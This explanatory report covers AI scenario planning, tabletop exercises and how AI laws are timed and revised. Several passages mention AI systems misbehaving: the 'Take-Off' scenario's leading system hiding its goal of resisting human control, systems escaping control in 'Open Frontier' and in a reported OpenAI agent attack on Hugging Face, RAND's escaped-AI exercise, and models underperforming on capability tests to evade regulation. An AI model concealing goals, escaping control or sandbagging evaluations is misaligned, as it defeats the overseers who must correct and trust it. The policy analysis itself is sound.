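Forecasts for AI differ by years, and a ministry that has to sign a ten-year contract cannot wait for forecasters to agree. Scenario planning lets it test the decision against several plausible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Herman Kahn used the method at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, and the oil company Shell took it up around 1970. A related method is the tabletop exercise, in which participants act as governments and companies in an imagined crisis.

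### How scenario planning works

Planners usually follow five steps:

1. They choose the decision, including who will make it and how long it will bind them.
2. They pick the critical uncertainties, meaning the factors that could change the outcome most and that nobody can predict well.
3. They combine different outcomes of these uncertainties into a few distinct futures and discard combinations that contradict themselves.
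4. They test every option in every future and note where it fails.
5. They set warning signs that would show which future is approaching, and decide in advance how the plan will change if one appears.

Anything planners can predict, such as an ageing population, belongs in every scenario. Planners often leave out probabilities because an official who hears that one scenario is 60 per cent likely may prepare only for that one. The fifth step works like an AI company's if-then commitment. Without a measurement and a named person who must act on it, the organisation will probably keep to its original plan.

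Several governments have applied the method to AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted. Britain has produced a common set of scenarios for all its departments.

### The British government's five futures

The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 possible futures. After checking every outcome against the others, they kept 13 combinations that made sense, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

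The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced that set in June 2026. It uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces and how far countries cooperate.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Work in Britain | Control and misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences generally keep pace with attacks |
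| Open Frontier | As capable as in Slow Burn, with freely downloadable models close behind the best | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors | Attackers generally stay ahead, and some systems escape control |
| Augmented Growth | Can do most of what a remote worker does | Unemployment stays stable | Allies share safety standards, and AI is mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As capable as in Augmented Growth | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and profits go abroad | AI is generally safe, but serious misuse continues |
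| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | Unemployment exceeds recession levels despite rapid growth | The leading system hides its goal of resisting human control |

The office leaves new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials can add their own policy and see what it changes. It generally assumes that more capable AI will be used more widely, but concedes that legal barriers or limited access could prevent this.

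Departments across government have used the scenarios to test their policies. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as certain and chose only the last three scenarios in the table. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about whether these futures were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff. This kept the work focused on how to deploy AI, govern it and capture its value, which the department cared about most. But without a scenario in which AI improves slowly, the exercise could not expose plans that would fail if AI falls short of expectations, such as training fewer doctors because software is expected to do part of their work.

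The 2023 scenarios dated quickly. The office did not publish them until April 2025, and within 14 months it had rewritten all of them. Slow Burn replaced the slowest scenario, "AI Disappoints", but even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code. The office also corrected its reasoning about job losses. It raised adoption from 3 to 5 on a five-point scale in the mass-displacement scenario, because firms cannot replace workers with AI they have not adopted.

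Events similar to parts of the new scenarios happened within weeks. In Transformation Economy, the office mentions American limits on access to the leading models only as a possibility for the 2030s, but the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models the same month. In Open Frontier, AI systems occasionally become attackers after their operators lose control of them, which is roughly what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so these events do not discredit the set, but they do mean that a department should plan now for losing access to a model and for attacks by runaway agents, whichever scenario it finds most likely.

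### The OECD's four rates of progress

The OECD asked a narrower question about how capable the best AI will be in 2030. For *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine technical experts, reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and extended METR's trend in 50 per cent time horizons.

| Scenario | What happens to the trend | Length of software task in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
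|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | It ends after one more doubling | 4 hours | The speed of airliners after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | The doubling time stays the same | 24 days | The power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

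The "days" in these figures appear to be 24 hours long. If a time horizon of two hours in October 2025 doubles every seven months, it reaches about 560 hours by mid-2030, which is 23 or 24 days of continuous work but about 70 eight-hour working days. A planner who reads the figure as 24 working days would underestimate the time horizon in the third scenario by a factor of nearly three.

Hobbs and colleagues also score each future on nine abilities, where 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the fastest scenario, the best systems reach 5 on seven abilities and 4 on the other two, which are handling objects and operating as robots in the real world. Each scenario has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, software keeps improving but machines remain clumsy, which is relevant to a care home that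 wants robots.

The experts mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but thought a much wider range was plausible. The paper therefore gives no probabilities and concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four futures.

Part of the slowest scenario was out of date before publication in February 2026. In that scenario, the four-hour limit lasts until 2030, but Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it in METR's January measurements. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues described. They allow for this, noting that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

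According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios informed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The scenarios do not describe how people use AI, what happens to jobs or how governments react, so a department that relied on them would have to work out those consequences itself.

### AI 2027, a single detailed story

*AI 2027* describes one future almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. They based it on trends, wargames, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. It follows a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming and then its research. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The story has two endings, one in which the race with China continues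 and one in which OpenBrain slows down.

Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027* describes the essay as remarkably accurate, though it misdated some events. For instance, it placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.

A detailed scenario makes it easier to see who would have to decide what, and when. Its dates also let readers check it against events. But every added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. If a scenario depends on ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is 11 per cent. Readers still tend to find a vivid scenario more believable than a vague one, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

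The story reached policymakers anyway, including US Vice President JD Vance, who told a New York Times columnist in May 2025 that he had read it. Within days of the story's publication, *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025), from the ASU Future of Being Human initiative, used it to test existing principles for responsible innovation. An OpenAI research tool wrote that report and a human editor reviewed it, so it is evidence of how people used the story, not of how well the principles would hold up.

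Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were accurate, but the story made an important mistake about how far ahead the leading company would be. In the story, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated in February 2026 that the real lead among the top American companies was two months at most. A company with a nine-month lead could stop for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. The slowdown ending is therefore harder to achieve in reality than in the story, unless several companies agree to slow down or a government requires it.

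The pace is a closer match. The group calculated that if progress continued at its 2025 rate, about two-thirds of the predicted rate, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if computing power and staff grew more slowly. However, in the scenario, AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about 2. The two figures are not quite comparable, because METR measured against an earlier period in which AI was already helping.

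*AI 2027* is a poor basis for choosing a computer system, because a plan that succeeds in that one future can fail in all the others. An emergency planner might still prefer it to the British or OECD scenarios, since it provides a sequence of events to rehearse. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Unlike the earlier scenario, *Plan A* recommends the future it describes.

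### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, facilitators describe a crisis, each team decides what to do, and the facilitators work out the consequences before starting the next round. Other players can take advantage of a planner's bad decision, whereas a written scenario stays the same.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that are racing to develop powerful AI. They choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and can act openly or in secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races between teams were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between rivals. Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to sustain. Cybersecurity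 was critical because a rival could steal what a team had spent years developing.

These findings come from facilitators' observations, and nobody ran the same games with different rules for comparison. If the rules allow a race to end in disaster, some games will end that way whether or not a real race would. The games are better evidence of what players overlook than of how likely any outcome is. A minister who watches an agreement collapse in a game because nobody could verify it learns to ask about verification, even if the scenario was far-fetched.

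RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises focus on the first hours and days of a crisis. Players act as senior American officials advising the president. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, cyberattacks cause deaths and damage in the United States, and the players do not know at first whether a hostile state or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. Their choices depended heavily on the answer, because retaliation makes sense against a state, while stopping an escaped AI might require that same state's help. RAND's recommendations included better tools for tracing such attacks, infrastructure that can withstand them, and plans for communicating with other governments.

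The Hugging Face attack raised the same difficulty on a small scale, because OpenAI did not trace it to its own test until days after the attack ended. If the target had been a power grid, officials might have had to respond during those days without knowing who had attacked.

RAND has also run an exercise with a comparison group. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan an imaginary attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The comparison makes this result more reliable than a facilitator's impression, but the result applies only to the models of 2023. By the end of 2025, as the AI Futures Project notes, OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their ratings of their own models'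 biological risk. An agency that relies on such an exercise has to repeat it when the models change.

### Planning a ten-year system

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits must replace its claims system with one that will run from 2027 to 2037. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a framework that such institutions should be able to use whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates. The table shows how five choices would perform in each case.

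| Choice in 2027 | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a ten-year contract for one company's model | Adequate, but cheaper models may appear | Outdated within a year or two | Outdated within months |
| Cut half the caseworkers in 2029 | Backlogs, because staff must still check most claims | Might work for routine claims | AI could do the work, but claims may surge as other people lose their jobs |
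| Keep records and rules separate from the model, so that the agency can replace it | Allows a switch to a cheaper supplier | Allows regular upgrades | Allows upgrades and the quick removal of an unsafe model |
| Keep a person responsible for every refusal, with a right of appeal | Catches frequent errors | Catches errors in unusual cases | Keeps somebody accountable, but needs more reviewers |
| Record each step and test new models on past claims | Shows where AI is not good enough | Shows which work to hand over | Shows when a new model behaves differently |

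The last three choices work in all three cases. The first two depend on a particular rate of progress, but the agency can make the second safer. Xavier recommends "if-then" triggers for controls where uncertainty is high. Instead of fixing a date for the staff cut, the agency could let AI approve routine claims once it makes no more errors than caseworkers on 5,000 past claims in two consecutive reviews, and reduce its workforce only as AI takes over their work. If successful appeals against the agency's decisions later rose by a fifth, staff would take those claims back.

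Under other parts of the framework, the agency would need staff who follow what new models can do. It would sort its uses of AI by the kind of risk and by how easily it can reverse a mistake. Wrongly stopping a payment can make someone lose their home, which is harder to reverse than a wrongly worded letter. The agency would also use several safeguards together, because any one of them may fail, and would redesign jobs and responsibilities before the software arrives.

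Xavier suggests reviewing the arrangements every three or six months, but the right interval depends on the rate of progress. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 1.8-fold between half-yearly reviews. If they doubled every two months, they would grow eightfold, and the agency would need quarterly reviews to keep growth between reviews below threefold. A measured change in the doubling time is therefore a useful warning sign in itself.

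Suppose the fixed contract with early staff cuts would cost £100 million over ten years if progress continues steadily, but £170 million if it slows or accelerates. The flexible design would cost £115 million in every case, £15 million more than the fixed contract under steady progress. The fixed contract would be cheaper on average only if the agency were more than 79 per cent sure of steady progress. Nobody can be that sure, so the agency does not need exact probabilities to compare the two.

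Xavier's three cases differ only in how fast AI improves, and the British scenarios add other problems. In Transformation Economy, AI makes skilled work such as legal drafting so easy that it overwhelms institutions. Applicants with their own AI agents could file many more claims and appeals than the agency expected. The US government could also cut off access to the chosen model. The agency should therefore keep a second model ready, preferably one it can run on its own computers, and make sure that staff can pay urgent claims without AI. It will also need to build new scenarios before 2030, when the OECD's end and the system still has seven years to run.

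### Whether the method improves decisions

Researchers have tested scenario planning less often than its popularity would suggest, and two of the best-known sets of experiments disagree about its effect on confidence. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that working with scenarios could lead people to widen their estimated ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement for most people because their ranges are usually too narrow. He argued that scenarios use one bias to counter another. Vivid stories seem more likely than they are, so they make people take neglected futures seriously.

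In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) found no general rise or fall in working experts' confidence after scenario planning. The experts favoured an investment more if it proved useful in a scenario and less if it did not. They also tended to prefer more flexible options afterwards.

The second study is closer to a government department's situation, because the participants were judging investments in their own field. It supports using scenarios to encourage flexible plans like the benefit agency's. It also shows that whoever chooses the scenarios influences which investments people favour. If the British health department's experts reacted the same way, three scenarios with capable AI would make them keener on investments that need it.

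Neither study shows that the people who used scenarios got better results. For AI, there is little evidence on whether scenarios change officials' decisions at all. The Government Office for Science reports that its scenarios are in regular demand, but it does not compare the decisions of teams that did and did not use them. Nobody has shown that players in AI games behave as real ministers and executives would, or that organisations that set warning signs act on them in time. Xavier acknowledges that the adaptive framework has not been tested empirically.

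A government could test part of this cheaply by giving half of its policy teams a scenario workshop and the other half an ordinary briefing on AI, then comparing how wide their estimates were and how many teams chose plans they could later change. This would take months, but the government would have to follow the plans into the 2030s to find out whether the workshop teams had chosen better.

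## How long each regime took and how each can be updated

An organisation planning to 2035 has to allow for changes in the law as well as in AI, so it needs to know how long a new rule takes to arrive and who can correct it if it turns out badly. The table counts the months from publication of the bill or draft rule to the date the duties apply.

| Regime | Months from proposal to application | Binding? | Who can amend it |
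|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | 79 (April 2021 to December 2027) | Yes | Parliament and Council; the Commission can change the list of uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 51 (April 2021 to August 2025) | Yes | Parliament and Council; the Commission can change the compute threshold |
| EU Product Liability Directive | About 50 (September 2022 to December 2026) | Yes, through national laws | Parliament and Council |
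| California's SB 53 | 12 (January 2025 to January 2026) | Yes | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 18, counted from passage in June 2025 | Yes | State legislature; a state office can add rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 5, or 17 for frameworks and audits, counted from signature in July 2026 | Yes | State legislature |
| China's generative AI measures | 4 (April to August 2023) | Yes | The ministries that issued them |
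| China's AI companion measures | 7 (December 2025 to July 2026) | Yes | The ministries that issued them |
| US review of models before release | 2, counted from the order of June 2026 | No, developers can decline | The president; agencies can change the benchmark |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; introduced in July 2026 | Not yet | Congress |
| US chatbot lawsuits | No proposal; *Raine* has run for 15 months without a ruling on liability | On the parties; appeal rulings also bind lower courts | Higher courts and legislatures |

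AGORA's *EU AI Act* dates the Commission's proposal to 21 April 2021, and AGORA's *California SB 53* dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025. The counts for New York and Illinois start late, so those laws took longer than their counts show. The EU's rules for AI in products such as medical devices will take the longest, at 87 months.

### How far AI moves during the delay

A planner can estimate this with the doubling time of METR's time horizon. If a law takes *L* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon grows during the delay by a factor of:

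2^(*L*/*d*)

At seven months per doubling, 79 months is about 11 doublings, or 2,500-fold growth. California's 12 months give roughly threefold growth, and China's four months give 1.5-fold. The EU's sixteen-month postponement alone accounts for a factor of about five. These results depend heavily on the doubling time, *d*. At four months per doubling, the 79 months give almost 900,000-fold growth.

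These increases in task length do not measure growth in danger. A 2,500-fold increase from one second to 40 minutes might threaten nobody, while a single doubling from 12 hours to 24 could matter far more if it let a model carry out a cyberattack alone. For many of the uses in Annex III, the length of software task a model can complete is irrelevant. A crude CV filter could reject people unfairly in 2021, and the harm from delay depends mostly on how many applicants such tools screen before the duties begin.

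The formula also ranks the laws unfairly. EU legislators wrote rules on hiring, credit, medical devices and much else for 27 countries, while China's ministries wrote 24 articles on one kind of service and relied on existing statutes for the penalties. The 51-month figure also overstates how long the EU's duties for general-purpose models took, because the 2021 proposal didn't include them. Counted from ChatGPT's release, those duties took 32 months and China's measures took eight and a half, so the EU looks about four times slower than China instead of 13 times.

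A law passed quickly can still fail to cover the incidents it was meant for, as California's did when its reporting duty left out the Hugging Face attack. Courts are slow too, but the *Raine* case concerns a chatbot that OpenAI has already released, so even a late judgment could compensate the family, whereas a late testing duty does not help people whom an untested product has already hurt.

### Delegated powers, standards and codes

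A delegated power lets an executive body change parts of a law without a new statute. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can add, change or remove high-risk uses in Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas listed there and pose at least as much risk as the existing uses. Adding a new area, or a new ban under Article 5, requires new legislation.

Under Article 97, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, either institution can block a change within three months, or six if it asks for more time, and either can revoke these powers altogether. Using them instead of passing a full legislative amendment may save only a modest amount of time. The Digital Omnibus, which was a full amendment, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, although legislators were hurrying to meet a deadline.

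Earlier drafts of California's law would have let the attorney general update its main definitions by rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but that power was dropped. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. New York's law is more flexible because it lets the state's new office make rules. China's ministries don't need a delegated power to revise their AI measures because they wrote them.

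Technical standards and codes of practice let officials change detailed requirements without changing the legal duty. Article 40 of the AI Act provides for harmonised standards and Article 56 for codes. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, on the ground that codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate. This makes a code quicker to revise, but a company faces less legal risk if it ignores one. In China, TC260 can rewrite the tests for chatbots without amending the measures.

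Product liability needs fewer amendments, because courts can apply the directive's general safety test to products that nobody had imagined in 2024.

### Scheduled reviews

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the AI Act's review calendar:

- every year, whether to change the bans or the list of high-risk uses;
- by August 2028, whether to add new high-risk areas or strengthen the AI Office;
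- by August 2029, the Act as a whole;
- by August 2031, how well enforcement has worked.

The first annual review was late. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months later. Officials consulted member states in May and June 2025 and looked at 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and the end of May 2025, so the evidence was about a year old when the report was published. Much of it came from press coverage, which was often too brief to show which part of the Act, if any, would apply.

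Most member states that took part in the discussions saw no need to change either list, largely because the rules had barely begun to apply. One state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission thought existing law was probably sufficient and marked the idea for monitoring.

The review found one gap, the lack of a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Legislators closed it through the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. If officials find another gap when no suitable bill is pending, closing it will have to wait for a new one.

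Postponing the rules has also weakened future reviews. By August 2028 the Commission will have only eight months' experience with the Annex III duties and none with the duties for AI in products, which begin that month.

Elsewhere the calendars are thinner, with reviews every five years for the Product Liability Directive and none for China's generative AI measures.

### Expiry dates and regulatory sandboxes

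An expiry date forces a decision, because a rule lapses unless somebody renews it. The clearest example among these regimes is the June House draft's three-year limit on preemption, which Congress never enacted. The FRONTIER Act dropped that limit but would put short expiry dates on orders suspending a model. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's delegated powers run for five years and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

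Whether an expiry date is wise depends on what happens if the legislature deadlocks. When preemption expires, the states get their powers back and can protect people themselves. If a testing duty expired, nothing might replace it, and companies that disliked it could end it by delaying the renewal vote.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company develops or tests a product for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and a plan they have agreed. It is different from the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, that OpenAI's models escaped from. Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running, alone or jointly, by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller firms.

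The Commission expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the rules. They will reveal little before the Annex III duties begin, because national authorities don't have to open them until four months before that date. They also suit a firm with a recruitment tool better than a frontier laboratory, which runs its most worrying tests long before it has a product to bring to a regulator.

### How compute thresholds age

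Legislators had good reasons to use compute thresholds. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that models trained with more computation and data had for years improved fairly predictably. The necessary chips were scarce, so officials could see who was preparing a large training run, and the burden fell on a few rich companies rather than small firms and users. A developer can also count operations before it has a model to test.

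Training computation is a weaker guide to a model's ability when the model reasons at run time. The computation used to train a model to reason counts towards the EU's threshold, but the computation the model uses on each answer does not. Suppose two companies use the same model, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. One runs a single copy for a minute on each problem, and the other runs a hundred copies for a day. The second company may get far more dangerous work out of the model, but the EU's presumption of systemic risk applies in neither case.

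More efficient training has a similar effect. Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by three each year. A model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need 10^26/3^*t* after *t* years. By early 2028 a developer could train an equally capable model with about a tenth of the computation, which is roughly the EU's threshold. By January 2035 about 5 × 10^21 operations would be enough, far below both thresholds.

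The fixed threshold also catches too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies will use over 10^25 operations to train models well behind the frontier. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes guidelines that let a provider contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk. A dangerous model below the threshold is classified only if someone at the Commission notices it and designates it.

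The AI Act gives the Commission ample power to update how it identifies general-purpose models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), officials can consider how many users a model has, how easily its use can expand and which tools it can access. They can also change the compute threshold or add other thresholds. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave 10^25 floating-point operations as of 27 July 2026. Caputo expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because a regulator with few staff needs a simple cutoff.

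Caputo wrote in January 2025, amid reports that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. The argument does not depend on those reports being right, because a count of training operations becomes less informative once developers have other good ways to improve a model.

#### What could replace them

Each alternative has a weakness. A capability test measures what legislators care about, but Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, objects that developers could train a model to do well on it, or have the model underperform to stay outside the law. Leaving the decision to an expert panel avoids this problem but makes it hard for companies to know whether the law covers them. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing until a future condition is met. Leicht concludes that too little is known about advanced AI to write a comprehensive law, but enough is known to impose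 transparency duties.

A test based on spending, as in the FRONTIER Act, applies to the developer instead of the model, so it still works if developers shift computation from training to use, but it misses a small company with an efficient method. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, would update automatically. However, it would also release the developer of a dangerous model from its duties because somebody else had built a bigger one.

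Caputo favours more transparency, stronger regulators and attention to other inputs, including data and the computation used at run time. The most workable arrangement is probably to keep a compute or spending threshold only for deciding who must test and report, and to use the test results to decide who needs stronger safeguards. If the threshold is wrong, a company then runs some unnecessary tests, or a model goes untested until officials designate it. Leicht's worry about manipulated tests still applies and is a strong reason to have outsiders run them.

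### What happened to planned adaptation in other fields

For decades, American regulators have promised to revisit their rules and have mostly not done so. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined 32 federal initiatives, mainly in health, safety and the environment. Only five qualified as planned adaptation, meaning that regulators committed in advance to re-evaluate the policy and made an effort to gather new evidence for it.

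More than half failed an earlier check because the researchers could not confirm that they had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, with no trace of a review. Some agencies had changed rules without gathering evidence. Others had gathered evidence but not acted on it. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its own rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the studies to change a rule.

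Air quality was the most complete success. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for major air pollutants every five years. The agency missed the timetable and began several reviews only after opponents sued and won court orders. It still completed reviews for six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

The reviews changed the regulators' understanding of the problem as well as the numerical limits. Early rules on airborne particles dealt with visible smoke. When studies found that smaller particles did more harm, the agency began regulating particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Congress had paid for much of the research, including a ten-year programme timed to inform the coming reviews. The AI Act also schedules reviews but has no comparable research programme, and the Commission's first review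 drew heavily on newspaper reports.

A five-year cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 380-fold in five years. Aviation is a better model because an accident starts the review. The National Transportation Safety Board sends a team to investigate each crash and also studies near misses. It then recommends changes, and the aviation regulator and others have adopted more than 80 per cent of them.

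Drug regulation shows the risk of relying on reports. Doctors were supposed to report side effects after a medicine went on sale, but to do so a busy doctor had to suspect the drug, question the prescription and find time for the paperwork. The problem is worse for AI developers, because an incident report may expose their own mistake.

The survey was informal, covered one country and did not test whether adaptive rules produced better results than fixed ones. The five successes it found were in fields where the technology changes slowly. The survey is good evidence that a promise to review a rule achieves little by itself, but weaker evidence about what would make reviews of AI rules work.

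### Flexibility, legal certainty and capture

McCray and colleagues found no agency that had enthusiastically promoted such reviews, and in the cases they studied the pressure came from outside, usually from Congress. Officials had reasonable grounds for reluctance. A rule that may soon disappear is hard to enforce, frequent changes look like weakness, and re-examining old rules uses money needed for new ones. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans.

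The EU faced this choice in the Omnibus. The Commission had proposed that the Annex III duties begin six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council kept only the final date, partly for legal certainty. This ruled out an earlier start, which was already unlikely because the standards were so late. The postponement itself did more damage to certainty, because it penalised firms that had already paid to be ready for August 2026.

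Flexible rules also give industry more opportunities to capture a regulator, so that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. Each revision is another chance to lobby, usually over technical details that few voters follow. Frontier developers hold most of the evidence and can attend every meeting, while a consumer group may manage only one. One-way powers, like the FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds but not lower them, make this worse.

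Rigid law only partly protects against industry lobbying, since companies can lobby legislatures too, and an outdated rule may suit established firms. Limiting what officials can change offers better protection. A statute can fix the duties and who owes them, while letting officials tighten or loosen numbers, lists and tests, based on published evidence and subject to a legislative veto. The Commission's power over the compute threshold is already close to this.

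All five of the American successes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. Aviation acquired that separation after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft in 1974. Critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the safety board's recommendations for fixing the doors, and Congress responded by making the board independent. Frontier AI has no independent investigator like this, and METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to study the Hugging Face attack.
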